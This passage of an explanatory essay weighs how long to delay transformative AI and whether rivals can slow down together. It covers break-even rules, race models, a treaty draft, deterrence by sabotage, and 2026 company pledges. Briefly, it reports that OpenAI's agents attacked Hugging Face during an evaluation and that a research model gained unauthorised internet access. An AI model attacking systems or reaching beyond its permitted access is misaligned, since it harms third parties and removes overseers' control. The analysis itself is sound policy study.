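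The complaint that nobody has explained how a reflection would work is largely fair. Karnofsky admitted as much in 2021, and added that even choosing which digital people to create first could be enormously important. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. Ord is wary of designing the process too precisely, because a formal procedure could get stuck. His fear is sensible, but somebody would still have to decide who takes part and when the reflection is over. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, the philosopher Felix Stocker wondered why people would ever want to stop if they really could do philosophy together for 10,000 years. His question, which Hanson quoted, has no good answer unless somebody makes those decisions.

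### A temporary ban on claiming space

Even Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. Claims to resources in space are a good candidate for such a slowdown. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company that controlled much of it could outgrow everyone else without using force. Almost all the resources anyone will ever use are around other stars, and MacAskill expects that, as things stand, whoever seizes them first will probably keep them. American policy is very permissive about private extraction, and it is unclear which private uses would break the Outer Space Treaty, the main international agreement on the subject.

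A ban would first need to define what counts as a claim. MacAskill suggests that new space laws could allow travel beyond the solar system only with international agreement, or if somebody verifies that its purpose is scientific. Inspectors would probably have to check a spacecraft before launch, since it would be hard to call back afterwards. Such checks would be demanding, but far easier than watching every small choice on Earth. Mines and factories in space would also be harder to hide than new software.

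Governments might accept a ban more readily if it began only when it was needed. One of MacAskill's suggestions is to start it once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. But if the space economy then doubled every six months while Earth's stayed the same size, it would match Earth's in a little over three years. Diplomats would have very little time, so they would need to agree on inspections and penalties before the ban began.

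The ban would also need to end at some point. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. A more recent example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members started with interim agreements, began to negotiate permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. MacAskill thinks the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

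An expiry date largely deals with Hanson's fear of a permanent veto, but it makes a very long wait unlikely. If a ban lasts 20 years at a time and has an 80% chance of renewal each time, it has about a 41% chance of lasting a century and less than a 0.5% chance of lasting 500 years. Expiry therefore suits a delay of a few decades much better than Ord's centuries. It also gives anyone who hopes to grab resources a reason to block the next renewal. Governments could reduce that danger by agreeing in advance on a fallback if the ban lapses, such as equal shares for everyone alive.

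### What would show that time improves decisions

People may not use extra time to reflect. The researcher Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quoted, doubted that careful, well-intentioned thinkers were the most likely to control the future. Evidence that more time helps would therefore have to be based on how people actually behave, including their usual rivalries.

The treatment of beings that can't speak up for themselves would be a good test of whether more time and progress lead to a better outcome. If countries reliably treated farm animals better as they became richer and better educated, it would suggest that people can correct moral mistakes without pressure from the victims. So far, the growth of factory farming is evidence against this.

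Researchers could also test reflection directly by giving groups with very different values months to discuss how to share out outer space, with AI advisers from several companies. Some groups should hear the same arguments in a different order. If the groups moved towards similar conclusions whatever the order, and still held them a year later, we would have more reason to trust a longer reflection. If the result depended mostly on which argument or adviser came first, more time might only make people surer of views they had reached by accident.

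Interim agreements provide evidence about power as well as opinion. Historians could check whether the permanent agreements gave weaker countries better terms, and whether the countries that had gained most from the interim rules agreed to give those rules up. If powerful countries usually kept their advantages, postponing a decision would be much less valuable unless the interim agreement also limited what they could do in the meantime.

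## What does waiting cost?

More time might make AI safer and help people make better collective decisions, but about 60 million people die every year, and advanced AI might save many of them. A delay could also leave people poorer and exposed to other dangers for longer. Anyone who favours caution therefore needs a way to tell when another year of waiting would do more harm than good.

### The break-even rule

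A year's delay is worth it if the value lost by waiting is less than the drop in the probability of catastrophe multiplied by the value a catastrophe would destroy.

About 0.75% of the 8 billion or so people now alive die each year. If we count only their lives, and assume that AI would have prevented all those deaths and that a catastrophe would kill everyone, a year's delay means as many deaths, on average, as a 0.75% chance of catastrophe. To make up for that, the delay must cut the risk by about 0.75 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.25%. The exact figure is a little lower, because those people die because of the delay only if AI would have gone well. If the chance of catastrophe is 20%, a year's delay has to cut it by about 0.6 points.

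AI might prevent only some deaths, or postpone them by only a few years. The table gives examples with invented numbers, assuming that people have 40 years left on average without AI.

| What AI would do | Years of life lost through a year's delay | Years of life lost if everyone died | Fall in risk needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give one dying person in ten 10 more years | 60 million | 328 billion | 0.02 points |
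| Give every dying person 10 more years | 600 million | 400 billion | 0.15 points |
| Give everyone 1,400 more years | 84 billion | 11.2 trillion | 0.75 points |

With much longer lives, someone who dies while waiting misses 1,400 years instead of 10, but a catastrophe would take those 1,400 years from everybody. Once lives are very long, making them ten times longer hardly changes how far the risk must fall to justify a year's wait, because that fall can't exceed the share of people who die during the year.

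New medicines take years to test and distribute, but delaying AI would still delay the cures it discovers. If a cure arrives ten years after the AI that discovers it, delaying the AI by a year delays the cure by a year.

### Counting future generations

The answer changes a lot for someone who also cares about how many people will live in the future. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, a large group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, humanity loses more than 10 trillion potential lives for every second it delays settling those stars.

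Bostrom concluded from this that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than hurrying, though it can look like an argument for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny part of what is possible, while extinction loses all of it. He calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. By the break-even rule, a year's delay is then worthwhile if it cuts the risk by only one ten-millionth of a percentage point.

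The calculation assumes that future lives will be worth living, that extra good lives make the world better, and that a life matters about as much whenever someone lives it. Bostrom recognised that people who reject the second assumption might reach a different conclusion. On a person-affecting view, extinction is bad because of what it does to people who exist or will exist anyway. Someone with this view has a reason to want fast progress, since people alive today won't benefit from humanity's survival if they have already died of old age.

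In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026) puts the interests of living people first. He expects AI to bring billions of them faster medical progress, much greater prosperity and a wider variety of products. He complains that hardly anyone asks him about the next few billion years except in debates about AI. He argues that in nearly all other decisions, people accept that such distant effects are very hard to predict.

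That is a good objection to detailed plans for the distant future, but the long-term effect of extinction is unusually easy to predict, because it leaves no descendants. Extinction would also kill the people Barnett wants to help, so his case for speed still has to pass the break-even test. Even if AI would prevent every death, his case fails if a year's delay would cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

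Barnett's earlier essay, *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*, disputes the comparison between AI and a giant asteroid. An asteroid could leave the world empty, whereas AI that replaced humanity might build a civilisation of its own. If that civilisation were as valuable as a human one, concern for future generations would give much less reason to wait. But it would have to be almost as valuable, because if it were worth half as much, the required fall in risk would only double, to two ten-millionths of a point.

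### Dangers that continue during a delay

The 2003 calculation treats delay as lost time, but wars and engineered pandemics could also destroy civilisation while people wait for safer AI. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) separates a risk that accumulates each year from a transition risk, which people face once, when they deploy superintelligence. The risk of nuclear war accumulates, so waiting longer increases it. Waiting lowers the transition risk only if people use the time to make AI safer.

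In Binder's model, people should go ahead once the chance of a safe transition is growing each year by a percentage no larger than the yearly risk from everything else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year and that safe superintelligence would remove them. If the chance of a safe transition is 80%, another year of work has to raise it by about 0.08 percentage points to justify the wait. That improvement is small, but it is 800,000 times what the 2003 calculation requires. For someone who counts future generations, the main drawback of waiting is therefore the risk from other dangers, and the lost time hardly matters.

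Only dangers that advanced AI would reduce belong in this sum. AI could make other dangers worse, for example by helping terrorists design a disease, and a delay would postpone part of that danger. But if AI that can do this already exists when a pause begins, the pause would leave people exposed for longer without the better defences that stronger AI might provide.

Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Spreading safety techniques might therefore not always reduce the risk, because a developer who learns how to make AI safer might launch it sooner.

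### The best time to launch, for people alive today

Bostrom worked out the person-affecting case in much more detail 23 years later, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a heart condition that will otherwise kill the patient. The patient could wait for a better surgeon but might die first.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, he expects medicine to permanently lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give people about 1,400 more years on average. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance that AI kills everyone is below 97%. If AI would extend the remaining 40 years only to 60, the limit drops to 33%.

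The 97% figure comes from comparing an immediate launch with no launch ever, so it doesn't show that anyone should accept such a risk when they could wait and reduce it.

Bostrom therefore also asked how long to wait. In his basic timing model, people face a constant yearly risk of death until launch, and safety research removes a fixed percentage of the remaining AI risk each year. The best time to launch comes when the deaths expected from further delay start to outweigh the gain in safety. His formula gives these delays:

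| Risk if launched now | Risk falls by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense mainly when the risk is high and research reduces it steadily but slowly. Waiting is usually pointless if research barely reduces the risk, and a short wait is enough if progress is very fast.

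This basic model exaggerates the cost of a short delay. Bostrom turns 40 remaining years of life into a one in 40, or 2.5%, chance of dying every year. The real figure is about 0.75%, because most people die late in life. If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting cuts it by two percentage points. That is barely more than the 1.9 points needed to justify the wait at his death rate, but over three times the 0.6 points needed at the real one. The difference shrinks over longer delays, as today's population gets older.

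Bostrom added that waiting looks better if people care less about distant years or are reluctant to gamble with the life they have, and worse if life after superintelligence would be much more enjoyable. These complications usually don't change the result from a short delay to a very long one.

When the delay happens matters more. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a finished system to study. He imagines a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, and then a slowdown. In many of his examples, the best plan is to reach that stage quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This depends on keeping the finished system under control while people study it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so it isn't safe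 to assume the danger starts only at deployment.

He also modelled safety tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail. A system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe would still pass four times out of five, so one pass is only weak evidence of safety. The best policy is to launch early after repeated passes and wait longer after failures, rather than fix a date in advance.

A medical breakthrough that didn't need superintelligence would make waiting much less harmful. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, Bostrom thinks a 50-year delay might do no more harm than a ten-year delay would today. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, even though existing AI might help bring it about.

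People also have different interests in the timing. Someone who is old, sick or poor has less to lose and may not live through a long delay, while a healthy young person has more time to wait. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off would therefore favour an earlier launch. Family ties can favour either delay or speed, because grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, while the grandchildren may want an earlier launch to save their grandparents.

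He doesn't recommend a policy, partly because a real pause could go wrong. If it came too early, people might refuse to pause again when another pause would be more useful. An exemption for national security could push AI work into the military, and a temporary ban could become permanent.

Critics still feared that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* would encourage recklessness. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström called it a case for accelerating AI, a position he found abhorrent in present circumstances. In the paper's forum discussion, one reader expected people to cite the calculation as general support for acceleration, although it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct all things considered, but that it could be part of a more plausible view. That defence is reasonable, but it means that people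 who give much weight to future generations can't take the paper's dates as an answer.

### How much danger wealth is worth

Bostrom mostly counted years of life, but a delay would also cost people income. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asked how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for faster growth.

In Jones's first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it brings a 1% chance that humanity dies out. People should continue as long as the yearly risk, multiplied by the value of a year of life, is no greater than the yearly growth. Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. For an average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000, so the value is about 6. A 1% risk is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain.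 If the risk were 2% a year, it would be as bad as losing 12%, which is more than the gain, so people should never start using AI.

As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them, so at some point they should stop using AI. When they should stop depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same benefit, they should use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the last, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a 4% risk.

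The second assumption limits how much wealth can improve a life. Even infinite consumption would make an average American only about a sixth better off. Poorer people have more to gain, so under the same assumption, someone who consumes half as much as the average American should accept a risk of up to 4% a year for 10% growth, compared with 1.7% for the average American. A delay that seems prudent to people in a rich country may therefore be a large sacrifice for people in poorer ones.

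In his second model, people face the risk once, when they adopt AI. The highest risk they should accept is one minus the ratio of their welfare without AI to their welfare if AI goes well. Jones calculated it for several cases:

| Benefit of each doubling of consumption | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almost the same as the last | 35% | 93% | 57% |
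| Half the last | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| A quarter of the last | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the bottom two rows, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk far more than infinite wealth does. Jones explains that longer lives and the risk of extinction are "in the same units", so the ceiling on the value of wealth doesn't apply to longer lives. The strongest case for speed is therefore medical, and most of the case for speed would disappear if AI made everyone rich without lowering the death rate.

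Caring more about the future lowers the acceptable risk if AI only makes people richer. But it can raise the acceptable risk if AI also halves the death rate, and Jones found cases in which people should accept a risk above 90%. The figure is that high partly because his model keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of at most 50%.

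All these limits come from comparing AI with no AI. Jones acknowledged that it might be best to wait while safety research lowers the risk, and to apply his calculations once the risk can't go any lower. Tom Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* (2024) extended the model to include pauses. In August 2025 Houlden corrected an error in his code and found that a pause was the best choice in some cases his original results had missed. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, so they should accept less risk than his figures imply.

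### When slow adoption is best

A society can adopt AI in some industries before others. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology might cause a disaster, after which some industries that had adopted it couldn't switch back. Nobody knows at first whether it is dangerous, but people become more confident that it is safe with each year that passes without a disaster.

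An industry should switch when the extra output from switching exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. The two economists calculate that loss by multiplying the chance that a disaster strikes at that moment, the chance that the industry couldn't switch back, and the output and damage at stake.

In their main example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half the industries that had adopted the technology by then would be stuck with it. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, the best plan takes about 40 years to bring the new technology to every industry. By their formula, no industry should adopt it for roughly the first 18 years, and the industries where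 it could do the least damage should then adopt it first.

If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take even longer, almost 60 years, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the long-run gains so large that a short delay matters less. This result holds only when the possible damage is greater than what the technology produces. When the damage would be small, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

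Companies will tend to adopt too early, because they pay for only part of the damage they may cause. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use of the technology, or keeping it out of the most dangerous industries until people are more confident that it is safe.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn simply because time passes. If people instead learn mainly by using the technology, waiting teaches them little, and it may be better to try it first in a few industries where they can undo mistakes. The paper leaves that possibility for future work. The model also assumes that the technology keeps improving whether or not anyone uses it, so the result supports slower deployment but gives little reason to slow development. The model leaves out the lives that a medical use of AI might save, and counting them would make such a long wait much more harmful.

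### Which values and estimates decide the answer

Values affect how long people should wait, though less than the break-even figures might suggest. Suppose again that the chance of catastrophe starts at 20% and halves with each year of research. People should keep waiting as long as the next year's fall in risk is greater than its cost:

| Who counts, and what safe AI would do | Fall needed each year | Years worth waiting |
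| --- | --- | --- |
| People now alive; AI prevents all deaths | about 0.75 points | 4 |
| People now alive; AI prevents a tenth of deaths | about 0.075 points | 8 |
| All future generations; AI ends other dangers of 0.1% a year | about 0.1 points | 7 |
| All future generations; no other dangers | 0.0000001 points | 27 |

The required reductions in risk differ by a factor of millions, but the waits range only from 4 to 27 years, because research that halves the risk every year soon leaves little to remove. Someone who cares only about people alive today could therefore support a longer delay than the extra year or two Amodei wants.

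A lower estimate of safety progress can reverse this. If research removed only a fiftieth of the risk each year, the first year would cut it by 0.4 percentage points. Someone who counts only living people should then launch immediately if they expect AI to prevent every death, but should still wait if they expect it to prevent a tenth of deaths.

The case for speed therefore depends heavily on how many lives stronger AI would save that existing AI could not. If current models can help find cures for cancer and slow ageing, governments could use them widely while holding back more powerful ones, and far fewer people would die because of the delay. Deaths during the delay are a much stronger argument for speed if this work requires superintelligence.

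## Can rivals slow down together?

People may agree on how long the world should wait for transformative AI, yet none of them may want to wait first. If one company or country slows down alone, it may just hand the lead to a less careful one. The caution frame therefore depends heavily on rivals slowing down together, which many people in the competition frame doubt will ever happen.

### How a race wears down safety

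*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill level minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

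Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it puts on a rival's success depends on what the paper calls enmity. At enmity 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, while at enmity 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's skill is random, and in the examples here it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

Suppose two teams have enmity 1, and neither knows its own skill or the other's. Both start with a safety level of 0.8, so each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 more to it than losing, so this raises its expected payoff by about 0.008. The cut also adds a percentage point of disaster risk in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The cut is therefore worthwhile, and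 the other team has the same reason to make one. They keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal and the chance of disaster is 50%. Both would have been better off staying at 0.8.

In general, when nobody knows anyone's skill, each team's safety level is 1 divided by the enmity times the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1. Halving the enmity between two teams makes them completely safe, while five teams with enmity 1 have a safety level of only 0.2. The paper's other formulas cover teams that know their own skill and teams that know everyone's:

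| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because teams can tell when to gamble. A team that knows it is weak will take risks because it can't win otherwise. If everyone's skill is public, the best team always wins, but it has to be careless enough that the second-best team gives up trying to overtake. Its safety level is then its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.3, the risk of disaster is 70% at enmity 1 and 40% at enmity 0.5.

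The race is safer if carelessness gives less of an advantage. If skill ranges from 0 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1, the risks in the top row fall to 0%, 33% and 42%.

In the model, each team chooses its safety level once, so it can't watch its rivals, respond to them or keep a promise. Nobody learns more about safety by waiting, and no government sets rules. Some of these simplifications make the model too pessimistic. It also assumes that every team knows exactly how much danger its shortcuts create, which makes it too optimistic, since real companies may underestimate that danger.

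*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence that people behave this way. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to what their opponent had just done, which the race model doesn't allow. A rival who responds to carelessness may respond to restraint as well.

### When rivals can respond to each other

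*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. In the model, each company can change its speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If the leading company gets ahead of safety knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits forever.

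The result depends on how large that risk is. If it is low, the companies race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable. There is instead a stable outcome in which a leader that gets too far ahead of safety knowledge stops until that knowledge or its rival catches up. At risk levels in between, both outcomes are possible, and what each company does depends on what it expects the other to do.

The risk of disaster can give rival companies a reason to slow down together. Suppose two equally advanced companies would increase their profits by 20% a year at full speed, but safety knowledge advances only half as fast. If both slowed to keep pace with safety knowledge, their profits would grow by 10% a year. Each would give up 10 percentage points of growth, so slowing down together would be better for both if racing carried more than about a 10% yearly risk of disaster. If they also cared about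 the harm to everyone else, they would slow down at a lower risk.

Hidden progress makes this kind of restraint harder because a company that can keep a new AI model secret for months can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Ignorance was safest in the older model, where the teams couldn't respond to what they learned. Openness can therefore make a single contest more dangerous but still be essential to a lasting agreement.

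Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimated how much one company can reduce the risk of catastrophe by slowing down alone. In the main scenario, three companies each put half their computing power into making AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one company almost stops this work, the others reduce their share only to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. If a rule makes all three almost stop, the risk falls to 6%. One company's restraint therefore reduces the risk about a quarter as much as the common rule would.

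A shared rule that delayed AI by at most a year would still leave a 47% risk. The number of companies also matters, as it did in the older model. The risk is 53% with two companies and 81% with four.

These figures describe a hypothetical scenario. Gan took the 75% from an AI Futures Project example and set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. But the model gives a clear reason to distrust promises to slow down. Once every company has slowed down, each would gain by speeding up again, because it would get all the benefit of being ahead and bear only part of the added danger.

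### What would make restraint stable

Countries have the same problem, without a government above them to enforce a rule. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan modelled a pause between a leading country and a follower, using these invented payoffs for each:

| | The rival pauses | The rival advances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| This country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

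A country gets a higher payoff by advancing whatever its rival does, so without an agreement both advance and each gets 1.0. Both would prefer to pause together and get 2.5 each, but each fears that the other will cheat.

Inspections can change this even if they often miss cheating. Suppose a country that cheats gets a payoff of 3.2 if nobody notices in time and 1.0 if its rival finds out and resumes the race. With a 32% chance of being caught, it can expect about 2.5, the same as if it had kept its word. The threat to resume is believable because a country that finds its rival cheating gets 1.0 by resuming and 0.6 by continuing to wait.

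A tougher penalty would reduce the need for inspections. If a country caught cheating got 0 instead of 1.0, a 22% chance of detection would be enough. But these are the lowest rates that would deter a government that weighs the odds as the model assumes. A reckless government might cheat anyway, and at a detection rate of 32% it would go undetected about two times out of three.

A lead gives a country time to respond when it discovers cheating. In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. The follower makes most of its early progress by copying the leader, so it slows down as it gets closer and has less to copy. The leader can therefore pause for longer than six months before the follower catches up.

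This safety margin shrinks during the pause if both countries keep adding chips. After one year a cheating follower could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7 months. As the catch-up time falls, the countries need more inspections, which eventually cost more than the pause is worth to them. In the example this happens after about 19 months. If inspections cost half as much, the pause could last almost 32 months, but at double the cost the countries would never agree to it. If the leader needed a month to restart after discovering the cheating, the pause would last only about 15 months.

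These dates depend on invented payoffs, so they are too unreliable to plan a treaty around. But they show that, to last for years, a pause needs limits on new chips or steadily better inspections. Matching commitments to do safety research would also help, by making the pause more valuable to both sides. In Gan's example, these commitments extend the pause to more than 25 months.

Rivals with equal computing power have more trouble slowing down together, because the follower could catch up in 4.4 months. That is too fast for the agreement to work at the original cost of inspections. This partly supports the competition frame, since a lead makes a pause easier to protect. But a country that is comfortably ahead may see less reason to agree to one.

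### A treaty to stop superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty that relies mainly on verification. They think aligning superintelligence may take decades. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that eventually included nearly every country.

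The treaty would ban anyone from training a model using more than a trillion trillion (10^24) arithmetic operations. Training that uses between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times as much computing as the treaty would allow. People could still use existing models and develop specialised AI, such as systems for self-driving cars.

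The coalition would have to know where the chips are to enforce the limit. Its members would search for existing chips, track new ones from the factory and give inspectors continuing access to data centres. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect many small companies and universities as well as large AI companies.

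The most controversial part is a ban on research that could lead to superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues dislike the ban but think the treaty would fail without it. Better methods are reducing the computing needed for a given level of ability by about two thirds a year. If that continues, work that needs the maximum permitted amount today would need less than a hundredth of it in a little over four years, and developers could do it without approval. Governments would check compliance with the research ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues think this is possible because at most tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

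Countries that broke the rules would first face diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If those failed, members could take stronger measures to disrupt the project.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the draft has drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers over chips and researchers. They answer that the present race could leave superintelligence in the hands of as few as one to ten people. That is a good reason to accept some new government powers, but those powers could still do harm, since the halt might last for decades.

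They thought in 2025 that the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but acknowledged that there was no political will for it. They also warned against waiting until companies had AI that could do much of their research. Inspectors would then have to control how people ran existing models as well as how they trained new ones, which would be much more intrusive. OpenAI's agents already complete nearly half of certain research tasks, so a treaty negotiated now would probably need some of those controls.

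### The threat of sabotage

In "Superintelligence Strategy", Hendrycks and colleagues put much less trust in promises. They think a voluntary halt would fail because militaries want the same dangerous capabilities that are supposed to trigger it. They are just as critical of a national project to build superintelligence first, because China would not wait passively for the United States to dominate it.

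Instead, they expect each power to deter the others by threatening to disable any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance or might escape control. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government could start by spying on a rival's project and then secretly corrupt its training. If that didn't work, it could openly use malware to attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and in the worst case bomb the data centre. Burying a data centre would add years to its construction and still wouldn't protect it from spies and hackers.

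Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists, but that governments need to make it safer. They say each government should explain in advance how it would respond to a dangerous project. They also want governments to build large data centres away from cities and agree not to fortify them, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. Inspections would help a government tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. Some inspectors could be AI systems that report whether a site is following the rules without revealing its secrets.

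The plan has a practical advantage over the treaty because governments don't have to agree about alignment. Each already has a reason to fear a rival's success. But if they all underestimate the danger of losing control, they may let one another build dangerous systems as long as nobody gets too far ahead.

Mowshowitz doubted that the threat would work by default. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, he pointed out that every power would have to believe that its rivals took superintelligence seriously, would attack to stop it and could succeed. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it gambled, correctly, that nobody would go far enough to prevent it. The threshold for superintelligence is much less clear than for a bomb, so a government might not recognise the danger or prefer to ignore it.

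He also expected that sabotage might gain only a few months, and that it would become harder as AI did more of the work and checked it for errors. Missile strikes might work better, but he thought an attack on many data centres would probably lead to full-scale war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the concern that new technology can make deterrence temporary.

The treaty and deterrence both need inspections, and both allow governments to disrupt a dangerous project as a last resort. Under the treaty, countries agree on a limit before anyone threatens to enforce it, so everyone knows what is forbidden and mistakes are less likely. Deterrence could begin sooner, but without a clear limit a government might attack a harmless project or wait too long to stop a dangerous one. The treaty would be the safer choice if leaders could be persuaded to sign it.

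### What companies did in 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), eventually had 1,386 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and the statement didn't commit them or their employers to anything.

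When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day. Connor Martin argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the companies were still in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, since none wanted to slow down without knowing the others would too. Shares in AI companies fell that week, which gave executives another reason to hesitate.

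According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited internet access. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quoted the company as saying the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but OpenAI gave no figure there. The pause was voluntary, and OpenAI could end it whenever it chose.

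While it was under way, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed on 29 September to four layers of protection:

- controls that monitor each model's abilities and alignment;
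- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of independent directors that oversees the rest.

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal requirements. It sets no penalties and no limit on how fast companies may develop AI. The text mentions possible future laws, and Amodei reportedly called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

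Audits could still make AI safer. In Gan's scenario, if every company raises the share of its computing used for safety research from 5% to 25%, the risk falls from 75% to 54%. But the companies also race faster, because each still gains as much from being ahead. If they also accepted a common limit on capability research, the risk would be about 4%. The accord therefore addresses how carefully companies work but does not limit the race.

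Competition law, unlike the accord, is binding, and it may discourage companies from coordinating. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that chatbot subscribers had sued the four companies on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Several executives saying the same thing in public doesn't prove that they made a deal. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

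American guidance already treats some joint research and standard-setting more leniently, weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Gan thinks it makes sense to distinguish rules about safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim an exemption would be harmless. Critics of government intervention fear it would mainly protect the companies already in the lead. A law that applied to everyone would make a private deal unnecessary, though large companies might still find it easier to comply than small ones would.

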